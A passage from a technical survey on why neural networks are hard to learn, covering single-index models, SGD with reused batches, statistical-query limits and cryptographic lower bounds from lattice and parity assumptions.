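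The d^(s−1) scaling is specific to this algorithm. For learners restricted to correlational queries, the lower bound corresponds to only about d^(s/2) examples. *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD* (Damian, Nichani and colleagues, 2023) shows that SGD reaches this bound when run on a smoothed version of the loss. For s = 4 and d = 1,000, smoothing reduces the number of examples from about a billion to about a million.

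### Changing the labels first

A learner can do better still by transforming the labels before it looks for correlations. Suppose the link function is h₄ and the learner multiplies the labels by √24, so that they equal z⁴ − 6z² + 3. A label is then above 3 only if z² > 6, which happens for about 1.4% of examples. If the learner replaces labels above 3 with 1 and all others with 0, the new labels have a correlation of about 0.07 with h₂(z), so the information exponent falls from 4 to 2.

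Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, define the generative exponent s* as the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can produce. Equivalently, it is the lowest degree k ≥ 1 for which the average of h_k(z) over all examples with the same label y,

E[h_k(z) | y],

is different from zero for some labels. The generative exponent is never larger than the information exponent and can be much smaller. For polynomial link functions it is 2 if the polynomial is even and 1 otherwise. All Hermite polynomials are therefore fairly easy, however high their degree. In a more extreme example, the label is z multiplied by independent Gaussian noise. The average label is then zero for every input, so correlational queries reveal nothing at all. The squared label has average z², which has exponent 2.

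The function z²exp(−z²) shows that transforming the labels does not always help. Its information exponent is 4, and so is its generative exponent. The reason is an exact cancellation. The function reaches its maximum at z² = 1, so almost every label is compatible with two values of z², one below 1 and one above. For the label 0.303, these are 0.5 and 1.756. A short calculation with the Gaussian density shows that the probability of each value is inversely proportional to its distance from 1. Here the probabilities are 0.602 and 0.398, and the average of z² is

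0.602 × 0.5 + 0.398 × 1.756 = 1.

The same holds for every other label, so no label gives any information about the average of z² − 1. The odd degrees vanish too, because z and −z have the same label, so degree 4 is the first that carries any information.

Damian and colleagues prove that a statistical-query algorithm with polynomially many queries needs a precision that corresponds to at least about d^(s*/2) examples. A spectral algorithm, which computes the main eigenvector of a matrix built from the transformed labels, succeeds with about that many. For d = 1,000 and s* = 4, that is a million examples, while a search without a time limit needs only on the order of a thousand. They also construct smooth link functions with any generative exponent s*.

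A problem with a small generative exponent can still be hard. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) shows that, even when s* is at most 2, strong noise can make efficient algorithms need far more examples than would be enough in principle.

### Two steps on the same batch

The squared loss and the correlation loss only involve products of the label with functions of the input, so it may seem that SGD can never transform the labels. This changes when SGD uses the same example twice. Suppose that a neuron's weights start at zero and that the first step uses the example (x, y) with the correlation loss. The weights become

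w = ησ′(0)·y·x.

If the second step uses the same example, its gradient contains the factor

y·σ′(w·x) = y·σ′(ησ′(0)·‖x‖²·y).

The label now also appears inside σ′, so the second step correlates the input with a nonlinear function of the label. Since ‖x‖² is close to d, this transformation of the label is substantial when η is about 1/d. The same happens to each example in a batch, because different Gaussian inputs are nearly perpendicular and interfere little with each other.

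This makes a large difference for the link function h₃, which has information exponent 3, because the square of the label has exponent 2 and the cube has exponent 1. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) proves that two steps on the same batch, of size proportional to d, are enough to reach an overlap that doesn't shrink as d grows. This disproved a conjecture by Abbe and colleagues that reusing examples could not improve on d^(s/2).

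In simulations, a ReLU neuron with 5,000 inputs was trained on batches of 15,000 examples. It had a clear overlap with u after two steps when the batch was repeated, but learned nothing when each step used a fresh batch. Neither method learned h₄ in a fixed number of steps. The target is the same for u and −u, so each step increases the overlap by an amount proportional to its current size. The overlap starts at about 1/√d, so it needs a number of steps proportional to log d to become large.

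Lee, Oko and colleagues turned this into a guarantee for the whole network in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024). A network with one hidden layer learns any polynomial link function to a small error from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors. For other link functions, about d^(s*−1) examples are enough if s* is at least 2. The proof assumes that the layers are trained one after the other and that each neuron has its own randomly chosen polynomial activation function.

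They also trained an ordinary ReLU network with 1,024 neurons on h₃. When it took 16,384 steps on a single batch, the network reached a low error once the batch contained roughly d examples, but with fresh examples at every step it did not find the hidden direction even after seeing about d² examples. *Repetita Iuvant* (2024) proves that repeating each example gives a similar advantage when SGD uses one example at a time.

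Reuse alone is not enough, because the step size also has to be large. Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, show this with an algorithm that never updates the hidden layer twice on the same example. It first updates the output weight with step size η and then uses the new output weight to update the hidden weights on that example. The output weight now contains the label, so the hidden weights receive a term with the squared label. For h₃, the number of steps is about the smaller of d² and d/η². For d = 1,000:

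- If η is below about 0.03, the algorithm takes a million steps, as many as ordinary SGD.
- If η = 0.1, it takes 100,000.
- If η = 1, it takes 1,000.

Repeated batches also lose their advantage when the steps are too small. For h₃, this happens when the first of the two step sizes is below about d^(−3/2). This may explain why the best known guarantees for gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps on a fixed dataset still depend on the information exponent, even though the method constantly reuses every example.

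When s* is 3 or more, repeating examples leaves a gap between d^(s*−1) and the lower bound of d^(s*/2). In *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2025), Chen, Wu and colleagues closed this gap for every generative exponent, up to logarithmic factors. Their algorithm transforms the labels through a modified loss function and, at each step, averages the gradient over many randomly perturbed copies of every neuron's weights. With a suitable activation function, the averaging cancels much of the noise but leaves the pull towards u about as strong. In experiments with z²exp(−z²), the number of examples needed grew roughly like d², as predicted.

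This method reduces the number of examples needed but not the running time. It uses about d^((s*+1)/2) copies, so it needs about d^(s*+½) gradient evaluations. For z²exp(−z²) and d = 1,000, that is about 3 × 10¹³, compared with 10⁹ for plain SGD. The spectral algorithm takes about d³ = 10⁹ arithmetic operations, while plain SGD takes about 10¹² because each step takes d operations. The learner must also know s* in advance to choose the activation function and loss.

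### Periodic targets

For any fixed link function, the running time is a fixed power of d. It can grow faster than any power if the link function changes with d. The standard example is

f*(x) = sin(u·x), where u now has length √d.

For d = 1,000, the sum u·x has a standard deviation of about 32, so the sine completes about 20 periods between −2 and 2 standard deviations. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' variance bound covers targets of this kind. These targets are also closely related to parities, because if S has an odd number of elements, the parity of the bits in S equals, up to sign, sin(πs/2), where s is the sum of those bits.

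This target is hard to learn even though its information exponent is 1, because its Hermite weight on h₁ is only √d·e^(−d/2), or about 2 × 10⁻²¹⁶ for d = 1,000. Nearly all of the target's mean square comes from Hermite polynomials of degree close to d, whose correlation with a random direction is negligible. The information exponent is useful only if the first non-zero weight does not shrink as d grows.

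Transforming the labels doesn't help either. Any function of sin(u·x) is also periodic in u·x and oscillates at least as fast, so its low-degree Hermite weights are exponentially small too.

These facts imply exponential lower bounds for statistical query algorithms and for gradient descent with adversarial errors in the gradients. Until 2026, no one knew whether these bounds also applied to ordinary SGD.

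### Where statistical queries mispredict SGD

Statistical-query bounds allow adversarial errors, whereas SGD's errors are random. Some bounds do assume random errors, but in a convenient form, such as Gaussian noise of equal size in all directions. SGD's errors depend on the data, differ in size across directions and change during training, so these bounds do not automatically apply to SGD.

Barzilai and Shamir collect cases in which the difference matters. In the simplest, which is their own, the input is a string of d random bits, each ±1, and the label is one of them, x_i. Every wrong bit agrees with the label on half of all inputs, so for d = 1,000, 30 examples identify the right bit with a failure probability of about one in a million. SGD on a suitable, sparsely connected network also needs only about log d steps.

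But suppose each query is for the average of a whole vector, as in a gradient step, and the oracle may return any vector within distance τ of the true average. Then finding the bit takes at least τ²d/2 queries, so either the number of queries or the precision 1/τ must be polynomial in d, which is exponentially more than log d.

The natural query for this problem is the average of yx/√d. In every example, the i-th entry of yx/√d is 1/√d, and every other entry is randomly ±1/√d, so a few dozen examples are enough to find the entry that never changes. However, the distance between the average vectors for any two of the d candidates is only about 1/√d, and an adversarial error of that size can hide the difference. Sampling errors do less harm because they spread over all d entries instead of concentrating on the i-th.

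The other cases have the same cause:

- For the average of random d × d matrices that lengthen no vector, statistical-query bounds predict that the number of examples must grow polynomially with d, but about log d are enough.
- For a hidden direction in a noisy d × d matrix, the matrix version of tensor PCA, the bounds predict d² samples, although gradient methods need only about d. These methods start near a saddle point, where the gradient is so small that an adversary could replace it by zero.

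In all these cases, the lower bound overestimates how hard the problem is for SGD. The correlational bounds for single-index models do the same when SGD reuses its examples.

### SGD as a random walk

Barzilai and Shamir therefore analyse SGD directly. In a network whose first layer is linear, the gradient for one neuron's input weights is always a multiple of the input. After T steps with fresh examples x₁, …, x_T, the weights are

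w_T = w₀ − η(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a_T x_T),

where the number a_t depends on the example and the current network. If the a_t were constants, w_T would follow a random walk with no preferred direction, and its overlap with u would stay at about 1/√d however long training continued. SGD would fail simply because it never finds the direction.

The real a_t depend on the examples, so the proof needs two further conditions. First, the population gradient must be small whenever the overlap is small, so that the walk has almost no drift. Second, rare examples must not have too much influence on the walk. If a_t were zero except on rare examples with a very large |u·x|, the walk would move mostly along u even without drift.

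To rule this out, Barzilai and Shamir define the gradient condition number κ. For one neuron, it is the largest possible value of a_t² divided by the smallest average of a_t² at any step. After T steps, the length of w is at least about η√(Td) times the typical size of a_t, and the component of w along u is at most about η√T times the largest size of a_t. The overlap is therefore at most about √(κ/d), up to logarithmic factors.

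Let ψ(r) be an upper bound on the length of the population gradient when the overlap is at most r. Over T steps, the drift grows in proportion to T and the noise in proportion to √T, so the drift exceeds the noise only after about 1/ψ² steps. By the general theorem, the overlap stays of order √(κ/d) until then, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem requires a small step size and inputs whose length varies little and that have no preferred direction, such as Gaussian inputs or random bits.

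For the sine target,

ψ(r) = (1 + √d)·exp(−(d/2)(1 − r²)).

At d = 100 and r = 0.1, this is about 3.5 × 10⁻²¹, so the theorem's time limit is very large. For networks with one hidden layer, Barzilai and Shamir also show that κ stays bounded if the activation function has a bounded slope that isn't typically close to zero. ReLU, GELU, softplus and the sigmoid meet these conditions.

The result is that for large enough d, the loss stays within a factor e^(−Cd) of its starting value, relative to the size of the neurons' outputs, for all of the first

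exp(d^(1/3))

steps. Here C is a constant. With n neurons, the probability of an exception is at most 2n·exp(−d^(1/3)), so any width polynomial in d is covered. The result even holds for a network of sine neurons, any one of which would equal the target if it had the right weights.

The proof works for any exponent below ½ in place of ⅓. The time is superpolynomial in d but not exponential. For d = 1,000, exp(d^(1/3)) is only about 22,000 steps, but for d = 1,000,000 it is about 10⁴³.

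Several assumptions limit the theorem:

- Training uses the correlation loss. The hidden layer's neurons then don't interact, and the proof can treat each one separately.
- The step size is at most 1/d, and the starting weights are Gaussian with variance 1/d.
- Every step uses one fresh example. Barzilai and Shamir expect larger batches to reduce the number of steps but not the number of examples.

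The same method gives a lower bound for fixed, bounded link functions. Ordinary SGD needs at least about d^(s−1) steps if the information exponent s is 2 or more, and at least about d if s is 1. This matches the rate that Ben Arous and colleagues proved for the version of SGD that rescales the weights, but it holds for much larger step sizes. For s = 4 and d = 1,000, the step size can be as large as about 0.03, up to constants and logarithms, instead of about 10⁻⁶. The result extends to deep networks and to targets with several hidden directions, but in those cases the input dimension must be much larger than the square of the first layer's width, and the theorem has to assume that κ stays bounded.

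Abbe and Sandon built a network that learns parities by SGD. Some of its gradients are exactly zero while it stores examples, which makes κ infinite, so the theorem doesn't contradict their result. Barzilai and Shamir leave open whether κ is large only for such artificial networks.

### Lattice methods

Some algorithms can learn the periodic target efficiently. In *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*, Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021) study labels of the form y = cos(2πγ w·x), where w is an unknown unit vector in d dimensions and γ is a known frequency. They show that d + 1 noiseless examples are enough to find w, up to its sign, in polynomial time. This is one more example than linear labels y = w·x would require.

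Each label determines γw·x up to a sign and an unknown whole number of periods:

γ w·x_i = ±θ_i + n_i, where θ_i = arccos(y_i)/(2π).

Any d + 1 inputs in d dimensions satisfy a linear relation λ₁x₁ + … + λ_(d+1)x_(d+1) = 0, whose coefficients the learner can compute. The same combination of the right-hand sides must also be zero. This gives a relation between the known numbers λ_iθ_i and λ_i, with the signs and the n_i as whole-number coefficients. The LLL algorithm, a 1982 method for finding short vectors in a lattice (a regular grid of points), finds this relation in polynomial time. The learner then only has to solve a system of linear equations.

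Like Gaussian elimination for parities, this method uses the exact value of each label, and it tolerates even less noise. The error in each label can be at most exp(−d³), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. For d = 10, the labels would have to be correct to more than 400 decimal places. If the lattice problems behind much of modern cryptography are hard, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the problem when the errors have size 1/d^c, for any constant c, and the frequency γ is at least 2√d.

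## Targets hard for every efficient algorithm

If the lattice assumption is right, the noisy periodic target is hard for every efficient algorithm. Most of the other lower bounds so far are weaker. For example, gradient descent fails to learn parities of many bits, but Gaussian elimination can learn them. Theorists have proved that two tasks are hard for every efficient algorithm: finding good weights for a prescribed network, and predicting the outputs of an unknown network.

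### Fitting a prescribed network

In 1992, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network of three threshold neurons, two hidden and one at the output, can fit a given set of examples. NP-complete problems are the hardest problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, so an efficient algorithm for one of them would prove that P = NP.

The proof starts from an NP-complete puzzle: colour n items red or blue so that no group on a given list has only one colour. The puzzle becomes a training set with n inputs:

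- The all-zero input has a positive label.
- Each input with a single 1, which stands for one item, has a negative label.
- For each group, the input with 1s at its members has a positive label.

In the main case, the output neuron computes AND, so at least one hidden neuron must reject each negative example. An item is red if the first hidden neuron rejects its example, and blue otherwise. That neuron accepts the all-zero input, so its constant b is positive, and every red item has a weight of −b or less. If a group were all red, the neuron would also reject the group's example, which both neurons must accept because it is positive. No group can be all blue either, by the same argument for the other neuron. Any weights that fit the data therefore give a solution to the puzzle. Conversely, a valid colouring gives weights that fit the data. The first neuron can use −1 for red items, n for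 blue items and a constant of ½, and the other neuron can use the same values with the colours swapped.

The theorem concerns examples that encode a puzzle and a network with exactly three neurons. A network with as many hidden neurons as examples can fit the same data easily. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns against confusing the problem of fitting data with a fixed small network and the problem of fitting it with a larger one, and gives an example from logic. Finding an OR of three conjunctions that fits given examples is hard, but any such formula can be rewritten as an AND of clauses with at most three literals each. For 100 inputs there are about 1.3 million of these clauses, and a learner can start with all of them and discard each one that a positive example violates.

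### Exact gradients

*Why ReLU?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) measures backpropagation's running time in bit operations rather than multiplications, to account for the length of the numbers. For ReLU and other piecewise linear activations, deciding whether a deep network can fit a dataset with weights that are fractions of limited length is NP-complete, and backpropagation computes the exact gradient in polynomial time.

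For polynomial activations of degree 2 or more, fitting is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of an NP problem. Computing one chosen bit of one gradient entry is also #P-hard. If further conjectures hold, no efficient algorithm can even determine the entry's sign.

Squaring causes the trouble because it doubles the number of digits. After 50 squaring layers, an input of 3 becomes a number with about 5 × 10¹⁴ digits, whereas a ReLU layer adds only a few. Squaring neurons can also multiply, since ab = ½[(a + b)² − a² − b²], so a deep network can compute anything built from additions, subtractions and multiplications. The digits of the result can be hard to predict even if all intermediate values stay below a constant.

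Rounding every activation to a fixed number of bits removes the difficulty, and computers round anyway. The theorem therefore applies to exact gradients in the worst case, not to how much computation a normal training step takes. The #P-hardness of fitting also relies on an unusual loss that extracts a single bit.

### Unknown networks with one hidden layer

Now suppose that a small network with unknown weights produces the labels, the inputs are Gaussian, and the learner may use any prediction rule. Goel, Gollakota and colleagues (2020), in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent*, build hard targets from a subset S of k inputs. The network has one neuron for each of the 2^k sign patterns w on S:

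f_S(x) = Σ_w χ(w) σ(w·x_S/√k).

Here x_S contains the inputs in S, and the output weight χ(w) is the product of the signs in w. For k = 2 and ReLU neurons, the formula simplifies to √2 · sign(x₁x₂) · min(|x₁|, |x₂|), a continuous version of a parity.

Reversing the sign of any input in S reverses the sign of f_S. Two targets with different subsets therefore have zero correlation, for the same reason that two different parities do. With 1,000 inputs and 1,024 neurons, k is 10 and there are about 2.6 × 10²³ uncorrelated targets. In general, learning networks with m hidden neurons requires either d^(Ω(log m)) correlational queries or correspondingly fine precision.

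Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks*, prove a stronger bound by hiding a function of two variables in a random plane. Eight ReLU neurons can compute an example,

F(a, b) = |a| + |b| − √2 · max(|a|, |b|).

Rotating the plane by 45° turns F into −F, so F has zero correlation with every polynomial of degree below four. Two random planes in d dimensions overlap by about 1/√d, and the correlation between two such targets is about (1/√d)⁴, or 10⁻⁶ for d = 1,000. This has the same effect as an information exponent of 4. With 2k neurons, the fourth power becomes the k-th power, so a learner restricted to correlational queries needs either exponentially many queries or a precision of d^(−Ω(k)).

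For a fixed number of neurons k, these bounds are polynomial in d. *Learning Narrow One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (Chen, Dou and colleagues, 2023) gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for any constant k with arbitrary output weights. It merges neurons whose weight vectors are nearly the same, because such neurons can almost cancel each other and are then hard to tell apart. *Efficiently Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks via Schur Polynomials* (2023) lowered the running time to (dk/ε)^(O(k)), where ε is the error. The exponent in the lower bound is also proportional to k.

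### Positive output weights

Cancellation between neurons is what makes these targets hard. If every output weight βᵢ is positive, the average of f(x)(xxᵀ − I) is a positive multiple of

β₁w₁w₁ᵀ + … + β_k w_k w_kᵀ,

so every neuron with a noticeable output weight leaves a trace in this matrix. For the target F, the same matrix is zero.

Until recently, algorithms for positive weights took superpolynomial time in k or 1/ε. Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026) removed this limit in *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time*. They use higher-degree averages to form a version of the matrix in which wᵢwᵢᵀ has weight βᵢ|wᵢ·u|^(2p), where u is a random probe vector. If |w₁·u| is twice as large as the other products and p = 10, the first term gains a factor of about a million over the rest, and the main eigenvector of the matrix points almost exactly along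 w₁.

Many probes produce a list of rough candidates. To improve a candidate v, the algorithm keeps mostly examples whose component along v is small. On these, the target behaves like a new network whose weight vectors are close to the parts of the wᵢ perpendicular to v, so the same method finds the direction in which v should move. The algorithm then discards candidates that match no neuron or duplicate another candidate. The total time is polynomial in d, k and 1/ε, however close together the neurons are.

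Zheng (2026), in *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs*, proves a similar result that also covers noisy labels and labels that no positive network fits exactly, though in the second case the guarantee is weaker by a factor of about k³. Neither result covers networks with output weights of both signs. It is still open whether a fully polynomial algorithm exists for those networks when the labels are exact and the neurons have no constant terms.

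### Planting a cryptographic function

Proving that no efficient algorithm can learn a target requires an assumption. The usual one is that certain cryptographic functions can't be efficiently distinguished from random ones. If small networks can compute such a function, then an efficient algorithm that learns to predict the outputs of those networks would break the cryptography.

Daniely and Vardi (2021), in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, use a generator that stretches n secret bits into n^s output bits, where s > 1. For example, 1,000 secret bits become about 32,000 output bits when s = 1.5. Each output bit is computed by applying the same rule to k secret bits, whose positions are chosen at random and made public. They assume that for every s > 1, some constant k and some rule produce output that no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably distinguish from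 random bits. One candidate rule takes the XOR of a few bits and the majority vote of several others.

In the learning problem, the public positions are the input, the output bit is the label, and the secret bits determine the weights. Given a string that may or may not come from the generator, one can train the learner on part of it and test it on the rest:

- If the string comes from the generator, a small network computes every label, so a successful learner has a low test error.
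- If the string is random, no learner can do better than guessing on positions it has not seen.

The test error therefore shows which case holds. So for a suitable distribution over bit strings, networks with one hidden layer are hard to learn if their number of neurons grows with the input size, however slowly.

Gaussian inputs require another step. The sign of a Gaussian number is a random bit, but a ReLU network cannot compute a function that jumps. Daniely and Vardi replace the jump by a steep ramp between −δ and δ. They also add a penalty, N(z), which is 0 when every input is safely outside the ramp and at least 1 when any input is on it. If f is the planted function, with values from 0 to 1, the new target is

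σ(f(ramp(z)) − N(z)).

On inputs where the ramp gives a wrong bit, the penalty makes the output zero. With 100 inputs and δ = 0.001, the penalty is active for about 15% of inputs.

Anyone who has examples of f can create examples of this network without knowing the secret. They draw Gaussian numbers z whose signs encode the bits x, then use the label f(x) to compute σ(f(x) − N(z)). An algorithm that learns the network would therefore also learn f. The final ReLU adds a layer, so this proof covers networks with three hidden layers.

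*Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) removes the extra layer by planting functions that depend on the input only through a whole number with polynomially many possible values. For each value, a group of neurons tests whether the number has that value and no input is on the ramp.

Chen and colleagues take their functions from a variant of learning with errors. In learning with errors, w is a secret list of whole numbers modulo q, and each example consists of a random list x and the value w·x + e modulo q, where e is a small random error. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can tell these values from random ones. An exact network cannot produce random errors, so Chen and colleagues use learning with rounding, which rounds w·x modulo q to one of p evenly spaced values. With q = 100 and p = 10, the value 47 becomes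 50.

The proof does not rest directly on the hardness of learning with errors. For polynomial q, known proofs that rounding is as hard as adding errors apply only when the number of examples is limited relative to q, but a learner may use any polynomial number of examples. The construction also needs rounding to be hard for algorithms that take slightly more than polynomial time.

Planting parities instead gives a statistical-query lower bound without any assumption. General bounds of this kind had seemed unattainable for exact real-valued labels. If any two candidate networks almost never agree, one query can measure how often the label matches some network in half of the candidates. The answer is 1 or 0, so 78 such queries can identify one of 2.6 × 10²³ candidates, although each query might take exponentially long to compute. This method fails on the planted networks because they agree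 with each other on a noticeable share of inputs.

### Noisy labels

With a little noise, one hidden layer is enough for cryptographic hardness. Li, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024), in *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, start from continuous learning with errors, whose examples are a Gaussian input x and the number

z = γ w·x + ξ modulo 1,

with a secret unit vector w and a small error ξ. Applying a wave with period 1 to z gives a noisy label for a periodic target with frequency γ. If z were random, the labels would contain no information about x. A learner that does even slightly better than the best constant prediction therefore solves the original problem.

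The error ξ is added inside the periodic function, so its effect on the labels does not look like ordinary label noise. For this reason, Song and colleagues proved hardness only for noise that an adversary may choose. Li, Zadik and Zampetakis add enough extra Gaussian noise to the labels to hide the difference between this error and ordinary noise.

The proof then replaces the wave with a ReLU network that equals a zigzag on the range where w·x almost always lies. For d = 1,000, the frequency γ = 2√d is about 63. Between −4 and 4 standard deviations, the zigzag has about 1,000 bends, so it takes about as many neurons. In general, the proof needs slightly more than √(d log d) neurons.

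An efficient algorithm for learning these networks would give an efficient quantum algorithm that estimates the length of the shortest vector in any lattice to within a polynomial factor. This is unusually strong evidence that the networks are hard to learn, because success on random secrets would solve the lattice problem in every case. The only noise level the result leaves open is exponentially small noise, where lattice methods can sometimes succeed. The result doesn't apply to networks with only positive output weights, because a zigzag needs weights of both signs.

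Even one threshold neuron is hard to learn if the labels may be arbitrary. Assuming that the learning with errors problem is hard, *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) proves lower bounds on the time needed to match the accuracy of the best threshold neuron with no bias term. These bounds are close to the running times of the best known algorithms.

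The corresponding assumption for bits is that sparse parity with noise is hard to learn. The label is the parity of k out of d random bits, and a fixed fraction of labels is wrong. If 10% are wrong and d = 1,000, the chance that 1,000 examples contain no wrong label is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶, so Gaussian elimination has no clean system of equations to solve. The noise has little effect on methods based on averages, because it reduces every correlation with the label by only 20%, which takes about 1.6 times as many examples to make up for.

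Learning sparse parities from noisy labels is assumed to take at least d^(ck) steps, and the fastest known method, by Gregory Valiant, takes about d^(0.8k). Gradient descent takes about d^k, which is close to the fastest known method. Its slowness on sparse parities is therefore a weakness of gradient descent only when the labels are exact.

### How secure the assumptions are

Each reduction proves that a fast learner would solve a cryptographic problem. A fast algorithm for that problem would therefore remove the lower bound, but it would not necessarily give a fast learner for all small networks.

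In November 2026, Anthropic published results on lattice problems that an internal version of its Claude model had found. The most prominent is a quantum algorithm that solves some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE in quasi-polynomial time, which grows only slightly faster than any polynomial. These are forms of learning with errors that have extra algebraic structure to make encryption more efficient. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), Anthropic found no faster quantum attack on mainstream systems without this structure, and no faster classical attack on systems with or without it. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that three of the four papers support the security of lattice-based systems.

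The lower bounds for learning assume that the unstructured lattice problems are hard, so the new attack does not weaken them. A similar quantum attack on unstructured lattices would undermine the result for noisy networks with one hidden layer, because that result assumes that even quantum computers cannot solve the lattice problem. The findings do not concern local pseudorandom generators or sparse parity with noise.

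### Targets that escape

The hard networks have a cryptographic secret encoded in their weights, and the theorems do not imply that networks trained on ordinary data resemble them. Some of the hard classes become learnable when the learner has more information or an easier goal.

A learning algorithm can get extra information by choosing inputs and asking for their labels. Chen and colleagues cite an efficient algorithm that learns any ReLU network with one hidden layer this way. They also prove that, if learning with errors is hard, choosing inputs is not enough to efficiently learn every network above a certain constant depth.

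The intermediate steps of a computation also help here, as they do with parities. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) examines how this changes when the steps come from several sources that work in different ways.

An easier goal can also help. In *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis*, Koehler and Wu (2025) allow arbitrary labels but compare the learner only with rules that still work after random noise slightly shifts the inputs. If the rules depend on k unknown directions and large inputs are sufficiently rare, fitting a polynomial succeeds with a number of examples polynomial in d for fixed k, noise level and accuracy. The exponent of d grows with k, and they give nearly matching cryptographic lower bounds, including one based on sparse parity with noise.
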